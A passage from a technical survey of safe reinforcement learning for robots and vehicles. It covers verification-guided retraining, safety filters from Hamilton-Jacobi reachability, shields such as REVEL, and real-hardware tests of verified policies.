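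The grid itself creates false paths. Suppose the cells are 0.2 wide and a car moves at most 0.02 per step. From the cell $[0, 0.2]$ it can reach 0.22, so the map includes a move to the cell $[0.2, 0.4]$. The map doesn't record where in that cell the car arrived, so the next step could apparently take it from 0.4 to 0.42. A car that starts at 0 thus seems to reach 0.42 in two steps, though it can travel at most 0.04.

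Jin and colleagues do not check whether a counterexample is real, because that would require knowing its exact start state, which cannot be recovered from the grid. They split the cell in either case and continue training on the finer grid. This makes the policy more precise where the failure is real and eventually removes false counterexamples, but it takes extra rounds. Halving a CartPole cell in all four dimensions would produce 16 cells, so the method splits only the dimensions that appear in the requirement.

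On six control tasks, policies trained with Trainify passed all 16 verification checks. For policies from ordinary training, a separate tool, Verisig 2.0, verified eight of the 16 cases. It was inconclusive on two and could not handle the other six, so this result reflects the tool's limits as much as the policies. In simulation, which gives a fairer comparison, violations occurred in three of the 16 cases with ordinary training and in none with Trainify. Rewards were about the same.

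Jin and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training, which uses no grid, so their results can't show how much of the benefit came from the counterexamples and how much from the grid. A better control would have been training on a grid with the same number of cells, placed without regard to the counterexamples.

### Changing what the agent learns from a failure

A restart determines where the agent practises, but the agent still has to find a better action by trial and error. Other methods use the result of a check more directly, to change the reward, the action or the network's weights.

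*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) turns the violating share into a penalty. Unlike the ordinary cost signal, this penalty reflects how the policy would act in nearby states. The method starts with a list of rules, each pairing a box of observations with an action to avoid there. When the agent has a collision that no rule covers, the method adds a rule that pairs a box around the current observation with the action that caused the collision. Whenever the agent is inside a box, the method samples states from it and runs the policy's network on them. If the policy would choose the forbidden action in 30 of 100 samples, the violating share is about 30%, and the reward falls accordingly.

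Formal verification could compute the share exactly, but it was too slow to run throughout training, so Marchesini and colleagues used it only to check the finished policies. They report that sampling gave almost the same values much faster. Sampling also needs no extra simulator steps, since the robot doesn't have to visit the sampled states.

In navigation tasks with a simulated Turtlebot3 and in standard benchmarks, agents with this penalty visited far fewer unsafe states than agents trained with ordinary costs, and performed better. However, an automatically generated rule forbids only one action. If a robot drives forward into a corner, the new rule discourages driving forward but not turning left into the other wall. The designer has to write rules for such cases by hand.

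In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification* (2026), Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues used a verifier to correct the policy. When the policy fails a check, the counterexample serves as corrective feedback, much as an expert's actions guide the agent in imitation learning. They tested this on Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Success rates rose, and training took up to 70% fewer episodes. In *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods* (2023), the same group had already used model checkers to evaluate and improve policies.

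A correct action gives the agent more information than a restart does, so faster learning is plausible. But a person or program has to find that action. A computer can search a small grid puzzle for a safe route, but a robot's continuous speeds and positions can't be searched as simply. The 70% saving is also the best result, so it doesn't indicate the typical saving.

The most direct method is to train on the verifier's bounds, as *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) does. The paper represents the physics as a neural network too, so the policy and the physics over several steps form one deep network. Tools from the α,β-CROWN family can bound where the system may be after $k$ steps. These bounds depend smoothly enough on the policy's weights that gradient descent can adjust the weights to move the bounds away from unsafe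 states.

Suppose a drone must keep its position out of $[2, 3]$ and the verifier's bounds after $k$ steps are $[l, u]$. The penalty is

$$\max(u - 2,\, 0) \times \max(3 - l,\, 0).$$

With bounds of $[1.5, 2.4]$, the penalty is $0.4 \times 1.5 = 0.6$. If training lowers the upper bound to 2.1, the penalty drops to 0.15, and it is zero once the upper bound is 2 or below. The method adds this penalty to the usual objective for reward and cost.

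Over-approximation would make the bounds useless if training began with 50 steps at once, so Wu and colleagues lengthen the horizon in stages. They train until the verifier proves the first step safe or they reach a limit on attempts, then move on to the second step, and so on. To save memory, they can also cut a long horizon into shorter pieces and use the final bounds of one piece as the starting box for the next.

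The table compares their method's results with the best results from five other safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The best horizon and the best reward often came from different algorithms.

| Task | Steps proved: Wu and colleagues | Steps proved: best other | Reward: Wu and colleagues | Reward: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
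| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The other algorithms did not train for verification, so part of the difference in proved steps probably reflects how easy the policies were to verify. But in simulation, each of the other algorithms also failed in every task from some of the 10 million sampled starts, while the policies from Wu and colleagues had no failures, even over full episodes of 500 steps. The proofs cover only the first 15 to 80 of those steps, so the evidence for the remaining steps comes only from sampling. A policy with the same failure rate as the policy that failed from 12 of 100 million starts would pass a test of 10 million about 30% of the time.

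### Repairs that break behaviour elsewhere

Updating a neural network to fix one failure can change its action in other states. Decision trees have this problem to a lesser degree, because moving one threshold changes the action only for states near it, though those states may be in several leaves.

The average reward of VESPA's CartPole policies fell from 496 to 423 during retraining, compared with 477 for the control. The medians were 492 and 500, so a typical policy lost little, but a few lost a lot. König and colleagues suggest that this happened because retraining episodes ended at step 200, while reward is counted for up to 500 steps, so a policy could learn to stay upright for 200 steps and fail later. That doesn't explain why VESPA lost more than the control, which used the same cut-off. Retraining from unusual start states may have taken training away from ordinary ones.

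In CartPole a lower reward means an earlier fall, so some of these policies became less safe after step 200 even as the proofs covered more of the earlier steps. VESPA's rule for accepting a new policy doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the number of proved steps. A rule that also required the reward to stay above some minimum would have rejected the worst of these policies.

To avoid losing earlier gains, Wu and colleagues keep a list of regions that came close to danger at each stage. While training for step 30, they still penalise unsafe bounds in the regions recorded for steps 1 to 29.

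If one policy still can't cover all the start states, the method uses several. The verifier finds the start states without a proof and groups them by the kind of violation, such as hitting the left obstacle or the right one. The method then trains a copy of the policy for each group. It keeps the original policy wherever it already has a proof, so a repair for one group can't damage another. When an episode begins, the system looks up the start state and uses the matching policy. Lane following needed only one policy, the two-dimensional drone needed four with fixed obstacles and two with moving ones, and avoiding vehicles needed two.

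This preserves the proofs, but the reward can still fall. In lane following, the reward was 44% lower than that of the best of the five other algorithms, though all five failed from some of the sampled starting states.

*Counterexample-guided repair* usually limits losses in performance by making performance part of the repair problem. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) describes a loop that alternates between two steps. A verifier searches for an input at which the network violates the requirement. An optimiser then finds new weights that satisfy the requirement at every counterexample found so far, while keeping the network's performance as high as possible. Old counterexamples stay on the list, so a later repair can't reintroduce those violations.

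Their experiments use networks with a fixed task, such as recognising handwritten digits, where performance can be measured on a training set. A reinforcement learning policy has no fixed training set, because changing its actions also changes which states it visits. Boetius and Leue (2024) extended the method to reinforcement learning by repairing the policy together with a safety critic, a second network that estimates how dangerous the policy's situation is.

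### Does the loop have to end?

Fixing every counterexample found so far doesn't guarantee progress towards a safe network. Boetius and colleagues prove this with a model that has one adjustable number, $\theta$. Its output, $\theta - x$, must not be negative for any $x$ between 0 and 1, so $\theta$ must be at least 1. The repair step picks the value of $\theta$ closest to zero that fixes all known counterexamples.

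The loop starts at $\theta = 0$. Suppose the verifier returns $x = 1/6$, where the output is negative. The repair raises $\theta$ to $1/6$. The verifier next returns $1/4$, then $3/10$, then $1/3$, and $\theta$ follows each time. Every counterexample is real and every repair succeeds, but the sequence only approaches $1/2$, so $\theta$ never reaches 1 and the loop runs forever. If the verifier had returned the worst counterexample, $x = 1$, a single repair would have ended the loop.

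If the verifier always returns the worst counterexample, the retraining loop is guaranteed to end for some simple models. For a linear model whose inputs lie in a box, the worst violation is always at one of the box's finitely many corners, so the loop eventually runs out of new counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues prove a similar result for single ReLU neurons. For whole neural networks, they show that the loop can run forever if the input region is unbounded. They could not determine whether it always ends when the region is bounded, which is the usual case in verification.

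In practice, any counterexample seems to be good enough for repair. Experiments on repairing image classifiers and ACAS Xu networks compared two versions of the same verifier, one that stopped at the first counterexample and one that searched for the worst. Searching for the worst often led to fewer rounds of repair, but each round took longer, and stopping early was usually faster overall. On the image classifier, falsification, which searches for counterexamples without proving that none exist, was about ten times as fast as the verifier. The efficient approach was to repair with falsification until it found no more counterexamples and only then run the verifier.

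The loops for reinforcement learning have no general guarantee of success either. VESPA stops after 11 rounds in CartPole and 5 in MountainCar, where 7 of its 60 runs ended without a full proof. Wu and colleagues limit the attempts at each stage, but the step that adds separate policies repeats until every start state has a policy with a proof. If the start region contains a doomed state, no policy can pass, however much it is retrained. The designer then has to exclude that state from the start region or change the machine, for example by fitting better brakes.

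## Can an agent avoid unsafe states while it is still learning?

Retraining from unsafe states allows the agent to crash repeatedly while it learns, which is fine in a simulator. A drone that learns in real wind needs protection starting with its first action. The usual solution is a second program between the policy and the motors that checks every action the policy outputs and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe or doomed state. Control engineers call this program a *safety filter*, and researchers in formal verification call a similar program a *shield*.

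### A number that separates safe states from doomed ones

A filter has to know which states are doomed. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, can compute this. Let $l(s)$ be the signed distance to failure, which is positive while the system is clear of the unsafe states and negative inside them. The safety value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts in $s$ and does everything it can to stay safe. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on filters that work across different robots, gives the equation

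$$V(s) = \min\bigl\{\, l(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\bigr\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The maximum picks the action with the best future, and the minimum compares that future with the present margin and keeps the worse of the two. If $V(s)$ is zero or more, some sequence of actions keeps the system safe forever. If $V(s)$ is negative while $l(s)$ is still positive, the state is doomed.

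For the car that brakes at up to 8 m/s², $l$ is the distance $d$ to the wall, and a negative $d$ means that the car has driven into it. The best the car can do is brake fully, which takes $v^2/16$ metres, so

$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{16}.$$

At 20 m/s, $V$ is 5 when the wall is 30 metres away and $-15$ when it is 10 metres away. $V$ is the car's barrier certificate with the sign reversed. An engineer had to guess the certificate, but solving the equation for $V$ derives it from the physics.

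A computer solves the equation by starting with $V = l$ everywhere and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. With each pass, $V$ accounts for crashes one time step further into the future. If wind or another disturbance affects the system, the calculation assumes the worst possible disturbance at every step, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. This protects against every disturbance within the assumed limits but can make the agent far too cautious.

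The exact method stores $V$ on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, but six variables would need a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used the grid method on systems with at most six variables. A lidar robot has more than six sensor readings.

### Learning the value from experience

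Reinforcement learning can estimate $V$ from sampled steps, without a grid or a written model. The equation above is unsuitable for this because incorrect values of $V$ can also satisfy it. If a network initially outputs $V = -100$ for every state and $l$ never falls that low, the right-hand side is also $-100$ everywhere, so no amount of data will correct the error.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solve this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

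$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, l(s) + \gamma \min\bigl\{\, l(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\bigr\}.$$

For a car parked 5 metres from the wall, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same bad guess, the first update gives $0.05 - 99 = -98.95$, which reduces the error by 1%, from 105 to 103.95. After 500 updates the error is below 1. In general, each update shrinks the gap between any two guesses to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so there is only one solution and the updates converge to it. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ it ends immediately, and the current margin is the final result.

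Fisac and colleagues compared the learned results with exact solutions and then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, three times the practical limit of the grid method. However, a learned $V$ comes without a guarantee.

The discount is part of the problem because it makes $V$ too optimistic. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 24 metres from a wall, will hit it even under full braking because it needs 25 metres to stop, so its true value is $-1$. With ten decisions per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted equation gives about $+1.1$, because it gives some weight to the positive margins of the first two seconds. A filter that treated every positive value as safe would allow the crash. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the result is about $-0.8$, which has the right sign, but the error then shrinks by only 0.1% per update.

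*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) points out that the discount keeps the learned function from meeting the formal definition of a safety filter. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes another discounted equation, meant to preserve the boundary between safe and doomed states. Even with a perfect equation, the network would still make approximation errors, which are hard to bound in states that are rare in its training data.

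### When the filter takes over

The simplest filter lets the learner take any action while $V$ is positive and switches to the safest available action when $V$ reaches zero. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) gives this rule for a system that the filter monitors continuously. A filter that acts in discrete time steps has to check $V$ one step ahead. If the car holds its speed of 20 m/s from 30 metres away, $V$ falls by 2 every tenth of a second, from 5 to 3 to 1 to $-1$. The filter therefore has to brake when $V$ is still 1, with the wall 26 metres away.

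Full braking at that point is abrupt and stops the car a metre short of the wall. The filter in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) instead chooses the safe action closest to the learner's proposed action. The car then brakes at about 4 m/s² for one step, which brings $V$ to zero, and brakes fully after that.

A policy that doesn't account for the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, which makes the machine jerk back and forth at the boundary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore trains the policy with the same filter it will have in deployment, so that it learns to avoid needless overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy with its filter in place. If the filter finds no acceptable action, it chooses one with lower predicted harm, which might make a crash it can't prevent less severe.

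### Does filtering cost reward?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not lower the reward the agent can eventually reach, although many researchers have assumed that a filter slows learning and leaves the agent with a worse policy. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the states that can be kept safe.

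The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. If the agent tries to accelerate towards the wall and the filter brakes instead, the agent treats the braking as the result of its action. Learning with the filter is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any algorithm that converges on such problems also converges here. The filter never changes a safe action, so the agent can still follow the best safe policy. The theorem also requires every episode to start in a state from which the agent can be kept safe.

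They tested the idea on two tasks with a simulated two-wheeled robot. In one it has to reach a goal without touching four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall, and in the other it has to circle quickly inside a wall. They used reinforcement learning in a simulator to learn a fallback policy and a safety value, and built two filters from these:

- The value-based filter rejects an action if the learned value rates it as unsafe.
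- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by a series of fallback actions. It allows the proposed action only if the simulated robot reaches a known safe state, such as a standstill, within a fixed number of steps.

With five random seeds per task, the rollout-based filter had no violations during training. The value-based filter had some because of errors in the learned value, but fewer than either method without a filter. The unfiltered methods were soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm trained here with episodes that ended at any violation, and CPO, which limits the average cost. CPO had the most violations on the goal task, and SAC had the most on the circling task.

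Neither filter reduced the final reward. On the goal task, both did as well as plain SAC, while CPO earned much less in the 100,000 steps allowed and caught up only with longer training. On the circling task, the rollout-based filter led to faster learning and a higher final reward than any other method. An unprotected robot moving fast on this task often hits the wall, which ends the episode under plain SAC, so the filter probably let the agent collect more useful data.

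The two filters share the same learned parts but respond differently to errors in them. An error in the learned value can make the value-based filter accept a fatal action. A poor fallback policy makes the rollout-based filter more cautious, because it rejects any action after which the fallback fails to stop the robot. This holds only if the simulation is accurate. The robot was simulated, so accurate prediction was much easier than it would be for a real robot on a wet floor. The violation counts start after the filter was ready, so they leave out any failures in the simulator while the filter was learning.

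On a real machine, the filter can begin with cautious assumptions and relax them as data comes in. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, by Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, starts from approximate knowledge of the dynamics and puts a reachability filter around any learning algorithm. Ganai and colleagues explain that the framework uses Gaussian processes, which estimate both a quantity and its uncertainty, to refine the safety analysis with data from the machine.

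### Shields

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. The designer writes a requirement, such as "always avoid a collision", in temporal logic, and a program constructs a shield that enforces it. If the agent tries to turn left into an obstacle, the shield may make it turn right.

The original shields work on a finite model of the environment. Suppose a robot moves on a grid that has a pit and, beside it, an icy cell from which the robot slides into the pit whatever action it takes. One way to build the shield is to mark the pit as unsafe, then mark every cell where all actions could lead to a marked cell, and repeat the second step until no new cells are marked. In this example, that adds the icy cell. During learning, the shield blocks any action that could take the robot onto a marked cell. The marked cells are the unsafe and doomed states, so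 this calculation is a yes-or-no version of the one for $V$.

For continuous systems, a shield can be a few lines of code. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) gives one for a quadcopter with tilt angle $\eta$ and rotation speed $\omega$. The shield computes the command of a simple verified policy, $-0.48\eta - 1.29\omega$, and substitutes it for the network's command if the two differ by more than 0.59. At $\eta = 0.5$ and $\omega = 0.2$, the verified command is about $-0.50$, so the shield would accept $-0.1$ from the network but replace $0.3$. Some replacements are unnecessary, since a command can differ this much from the verified one and still be safe. Shi and colleagues designed the shield for trained policies, where an unnecessary replacement only makes the control less smooth. During learning, such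 a replacement also stops the agent from trying a safe action that might have worked better.

### REVEL: a shield that improves with the learner

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, object that a shield built before training takes no account of what the agent has learned. Their method, REVEL, updates the shield during training and keeps every intermediate policy provably safe. It combines three things: a neural network $f$, a simple policy $g$ that serves as the shield, and an invariant set $\phi$, which proves that $g$ is safe. The combined policy is

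$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if every possible next state lies in } \phi,\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The network may take any action that keeps the system in $\phi$, and the shield $g$ can keep the system there from any state in $\phi$. The proof therefore does not depend on the network's weights, so the learner can change them freely. This independence matters because verifying networks inside the training loop was too slow. In 2020 the best tools failed to verify any of the networks from Anderson and colleagues' experiments within half an hour.

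REVEL repeats three steps. It starts with a network that copies the shield, improves the network by reinforcement learning with the shield in place, and then searches for a new shield that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible and can still be proved safe. The shields consist of linear rules, each for one part of the state space, so they are quick to check.

In the car example, the first shield might brake at only 4 m/s². Its invariant set requires 50 metres of clearance at 20 m/s, so the network cannot explore closer to the wall at that speed. If the network learns to brake at 8 m/s² and the next shield copies it, the required clearance falls to 25 metres.

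Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks. Two other algorithms, CPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) with a penalty for violations, each broke the safety requirement during training on eight of them. The table gives the average number of violations per run on six of the tasks, and the share of REVEL's training time spent updating the shield.

| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL: time on shield |
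|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 5% |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8% |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 79% |
| Road with noise | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93% |
| Obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 87% |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 91% |

REVEL's policies performed about as well as or better than DDPG's on seven of the ten tasks. On four tasks, they did better than a fixed shield, two of them by a large margin. In cruise control, where a car has to follow another as closely as possible, the fixed shield made the car slow down earliest. REVEL's policy closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing, while the DDPG and CPO policies hit the car in front.

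REVEL's main drawback is its computing time. On the slowest task, shield updates took nearly eight hours and network updates took 72 minutes. REVEL also needs a worst-case model of the physics and an initial safe shield, both of which the researchers built by hand for every task. If the real machine behaves in a way the model doesn't cover, the safety proof no longer applies.

### Where is a shield needed?

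A shield that checks every action can make a controller much slower. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this on Particle World, where an agent crosses a flat area with obstacles. Their five best policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe decisions in all five. A shield prevented collisions but made the controller 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

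They address this by verifying the policy first and using the shield only where the proof fails. ε-ProVe, the sampling method for finding safe regions, divides the input space into boxes that look safe or unsafe. Marabou, an exact verifier, then checks the boxes that look safe and moves any box with a counterexample into the unsafe group. Searching that group at every step would also be slow because it typically contains about 60,000 boxes, so the method merges them into fewer, larger ones. Merging can add some safe states to the unsafe group, but this only makes the shield run a little more often than necessary.

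On Particle World the shield then ran on 29% to 45% of steps, and the controller was 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield. In robot navigation the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. Corsi and colleagues skipped the exact verification in the navigation task, so the boxes marked "safe" there have only ε-ProVe's statistical guarantee.

The method works on a finished policy. Verification took about two hours per policy on Particle World, and any change to the network could invalidate the results. Repeating verification after each of 100 training updates would take more than a week.

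### Avoiding danger or going back to it

Filters and shields need reliable knowledge before learning begins. Someone has to supply a model of the physics, a safe fallback, or a simulator in which the agent can learn a safe fallback. A wheeled robot can always stop, but a drone falls if its motors stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be a working flight controller.

Shields also limit what the policy learns. Each time the shield acts, the outcome doesn't depend on the network's choice, so the network learns nothing useful from that step. Anderson and colleagues account for this with a bound on lost performance that grows with the probability that the shield intervenes. A policy trained this way may be poor at recovering from near misses, because the shield always did it. That is harmless while the shield works, but if a sensor fault or an error in the model lets the machine get past it,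 the policy must act without help in states where it has hardly practised. The policies in these experiments were meant to run with their shields in place, so the results don't show how large this weakness is.

Retraining from unsafe states, by contrast, trains the policy on states near danger until it handles them well, and the policy can then run without a filter. But this method needs a simulator that can reset to chosen states, the policy fails many times during training, and there is no filter to correct any mistakes it still makes afterwards.

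A learned filter reduces this contrast, because it also has to learn its value function from failures. Oh and colleagues train their filter in a simulator, which moves the failures to an earlier stage but doesn't eliminate them. But one filter can then serve any number of tasks on the same machine, as long as the physics and the unsafe states stay the same.

It is unclear which approach gives the safer policy for the same amount of simulation. Oh and colleagues compared their filters with SAC and CPO, Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with DDPG, CPO and a fixed shield, and Corsi and colleagues compared their method with a shield that was always on. None of these experiments included retraining from unsafe states. Corsi and colleagues plan to use their method during training to make policies more robust before deployment, which would combine the two approaches. Ganai and colleagues describe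 a partial combination from 2019. Boris Ivanovic and colleagues used reachability to choose start states, but their method works backwards from the goal and aims to teach the agent to reach it.

A safety value could also be used to test whether failure is unavoidable from a start state, a test that ε-retrain and VESPA lack. For the car at 20 m/s, extra episodes could start only 25 to 30 metres from the wall, where $V$ is between 0 and 5. This would require an accurate estimate near zero, where a learned $V$ is most likely to have the wrong sign.

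## How well have checks made in advance predicted behaviour on real machines?

A proof that a policy is safe applies to a model of the machine and its surroundings. As *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) explains, verification can prove that a model contains no bugs but can't show whether the model is realistic. Finding that out requires running a verified policy on the machine, preferably many times. Researchers have tried this with a model racing car, an underwater vehicle and several wheeled robots.

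### A racing car in a hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained policies to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car around a square track of hallways. The car had a constant throttle and a top speed of about 2.4 m/s, and the policy chose the steering angle from lidar readings alone. The car could start anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the hallway. It had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take the first right-hand turn.

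The verifier, Verisig, combined the network with a model of the car's motion and a model of the lidar, which calculates each reading from the positions of the walls. The lidar model was the hard part because, when the car's exact position is uncertain, a beam near a corner might hit either of two walls, and Verisig has to follow each possibility separately. It could handle only about 40 of the real sensor's 1,081 beams, so most of the policies used just 21.

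Verisig proved seven of the twelve 21-beam policies safe, ran out of time on four, and crashed on one. Ivanov and colleagues then ran each policy ten times in a real hallway with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with them exposed. A reflective surface can deflect a lidar beam, and the sensor then reports that nothing is there. The table gives the number of runs in which the car didn't hit a wall, grouped by the algorithm used to train the policy (DDPG or its successor TD3).

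| Policies | Surfaces covered | Surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proved safe (2 policies) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, no proof (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, proved safe (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, no proof (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the surfaces covered, the proved policies avoided the walls in 91% of runs, and the policies without a proof did so in 90%. Ivanov and colleagues describe the 91% as a strong correlation between verification and safe behaviour. With rates this close, the result shows that the model was fairly accurate, not that a proof identifies safer policies. The proved policies hit a wall in 6 of 70 runs, which could not happen if the model were exact. The researchers blame lidar faults they could not completely eliminate.

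With the surfaces exposed, the proved policies were safe in 67% of runs and the others in 58%. This small advantage disappears among policies trained with the same algorithm. Five of the seven proved policies came from TD3, whose policies were safe in 90% of runs with or without a proof. Among the DDPG policies, the two with proofs did worse than the four without, but these groups are too small to suggest that proved policies are less safe. A missing proof meant only that the tool had not finished.

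Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five lidar beams near the corner. Four policies then avoided the walls in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. On the real track, with surfaces exposed, the same four had 0, 4, 9 and 9 safe runs out of ten. The simulated ranking was consistent with the track results, but the researchers chose the fault pattern after looking at lidar scans from the crashes, so the simulation explained the crashes after the fact rather than predicting them. They could not train a policy that coped with the faults.

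In later work on the same car, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) modelled the faults in more detail. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* used recordings of 115 real runs to train a network that predicts which beams will fail at each position. With one version of this network in the simulator, three policies that had been safe in 80%, 90% and 90% of real runs were safe in 88%, 92% and 98% of simulated runs. A fourth, which had crashed every time on the track, was safe in 29% of simulated runs. The match is encouraging, but the network had learned from recordings of those same real runs.

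Waite and colleagues then added another network to filter out the faults and proved that one TD3 policy could take the turn safely with the modelled faults present. This addresses the main cause of the earlier crashes. They left testing the verified system on a real platform for future work.

### Testing one kind of verdict

A trial can test a prediction that a policy is unsafe by reproducing the predicted failure. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues used verification to choose among 780 policies for a Turtlebot3 robot, all of which had reached the target in at least 96% of training episodes. They checked for situations in which the robot would hit an obstacle it could have turned away from, and for endless loops of left and right turns. In experiments on the real robot, the policies that verification had flagged proved to be flawed.

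This is good evidence that the counterexamples were real. One run can be enough to confirm a counterexample, because it shows where to put the obstacle, but no single run can confirm a verdict of "safe", which covers every situation in a region.

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, tested only starting positions that their check had judged safe. Their policy steers a BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle, into a docking cage. For each starting position, they computed bounds on where the vehicle could be at every step, allowing for sensor error. They judged a starting position safe if these bounds never touched the cage.

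The researchers ran the check from 500 starting positions, using data from a real water tank, and weighted each result by how likely the vehicle was to start there. The weighted result estimates how often the policy would fail in use, which an unweighted share of violations does not. It gave a higher failure rate than random simulations did, as expected from a method that overestimates the range of states the vehicle can reach.

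On the real vehicle, Dong and colleagues used only starts that had passed the check, because deliberately crashing into the cage would have been dangerous. They show a successful docking in which the bounds stayed clear of the cage throughout. They don't report how many real runs they made, and the number is also missing for the Turtlebot3 trial of ε-retrain. Without real runs from starts that failed the check, we can't tell how many of the "unsafe" results were false alarms.

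Two papers from 2025 come close to testing closed-loop verification on hardware, but each lacks half of what such a test needs. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) scored recorded runs against rules in temporal logic, which is a form of testing and not a proof, and used the scores to guide retraining. On a real Turtlebot3, compliance with a rule about smooth driving improved by 27%.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verified the whole control loop, including sensing errors, but only for simulated systems. One was an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway. The verifier proved that the aircraft would remain on the runway for 20 seconds if the camera errors stayed within bounds that covered 99.68% of those in a test set. With bounds that covered 99.7%, the aircraft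 could leave the runway under the same controller. The test images came from a flight simulator, and a real camera could easily produce errors different enough to change the result.

### VIA, from training to a real robot

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, published by Qisong He and colleagues in May 2026, includes training, a formal check and many physical trials. Its method, VIA, trains a wheeled robot to reach a goal in a 10-metre-square arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle, and coming within 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the episode.

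VIA is meant to limit the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. During training, it estimates the cost that one episode in ten reaches, raising the estimate when more than a tenth of recent episodes reach it and lowering it when fewer do. A separate network predicts the whole range of future costs. Training penalises the policy based on the high end of that range, with a multiplier $\lambda$ setting the size of the penalty, as in the Lagrangian method.

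The rule for $\lambda$ doesn't quite enforce the intended limit. It raises $\lambda$ when the average cost plus the one-in-ten cost exceeds the limit, which was 10 in the experiments. If 95 of 100 episodes cost nothing and the other five cost 100 each, the average is 5 and the one-in-ten cost is about 0. $\lambda$ then falls, even though the worst tenth of episodes costs 50 on average.

After training, He and colleagues check the policy in the states it visited during recorded runs:

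1. They assume that each number the policy observes may be wrong by up to 0.01.
2. The verifier POLAR, in a faster version that Dong and colleagues developed, uses Taylor models to bound the speeds and turning rates that the network could choose.
3. They take the lowest, middle and highest value of each, which gives nine possible actions, and simulate each action for one control interval.
4. The state passes if the robot stays more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle in all nine simulations.

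The *safety rate* is the percentage of states that pass. POLAR proves the bounds on the actions, but the nine simulations are only samples, and He and colleagues say that the result is not a formal proof of closed-loop safety. The check took about 2.5 seconds per state, or 3.8 minutes per run, which implies about 90 states per run. To keep POLAR's calculation manageable, the policies had to be very small, with 26 neurons per hidden layer.

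The researchers then ran 500 trials of the VIA policy on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot, in a laboratory with the same layout as the simulation.

| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate | 99.1% | 99.2% |

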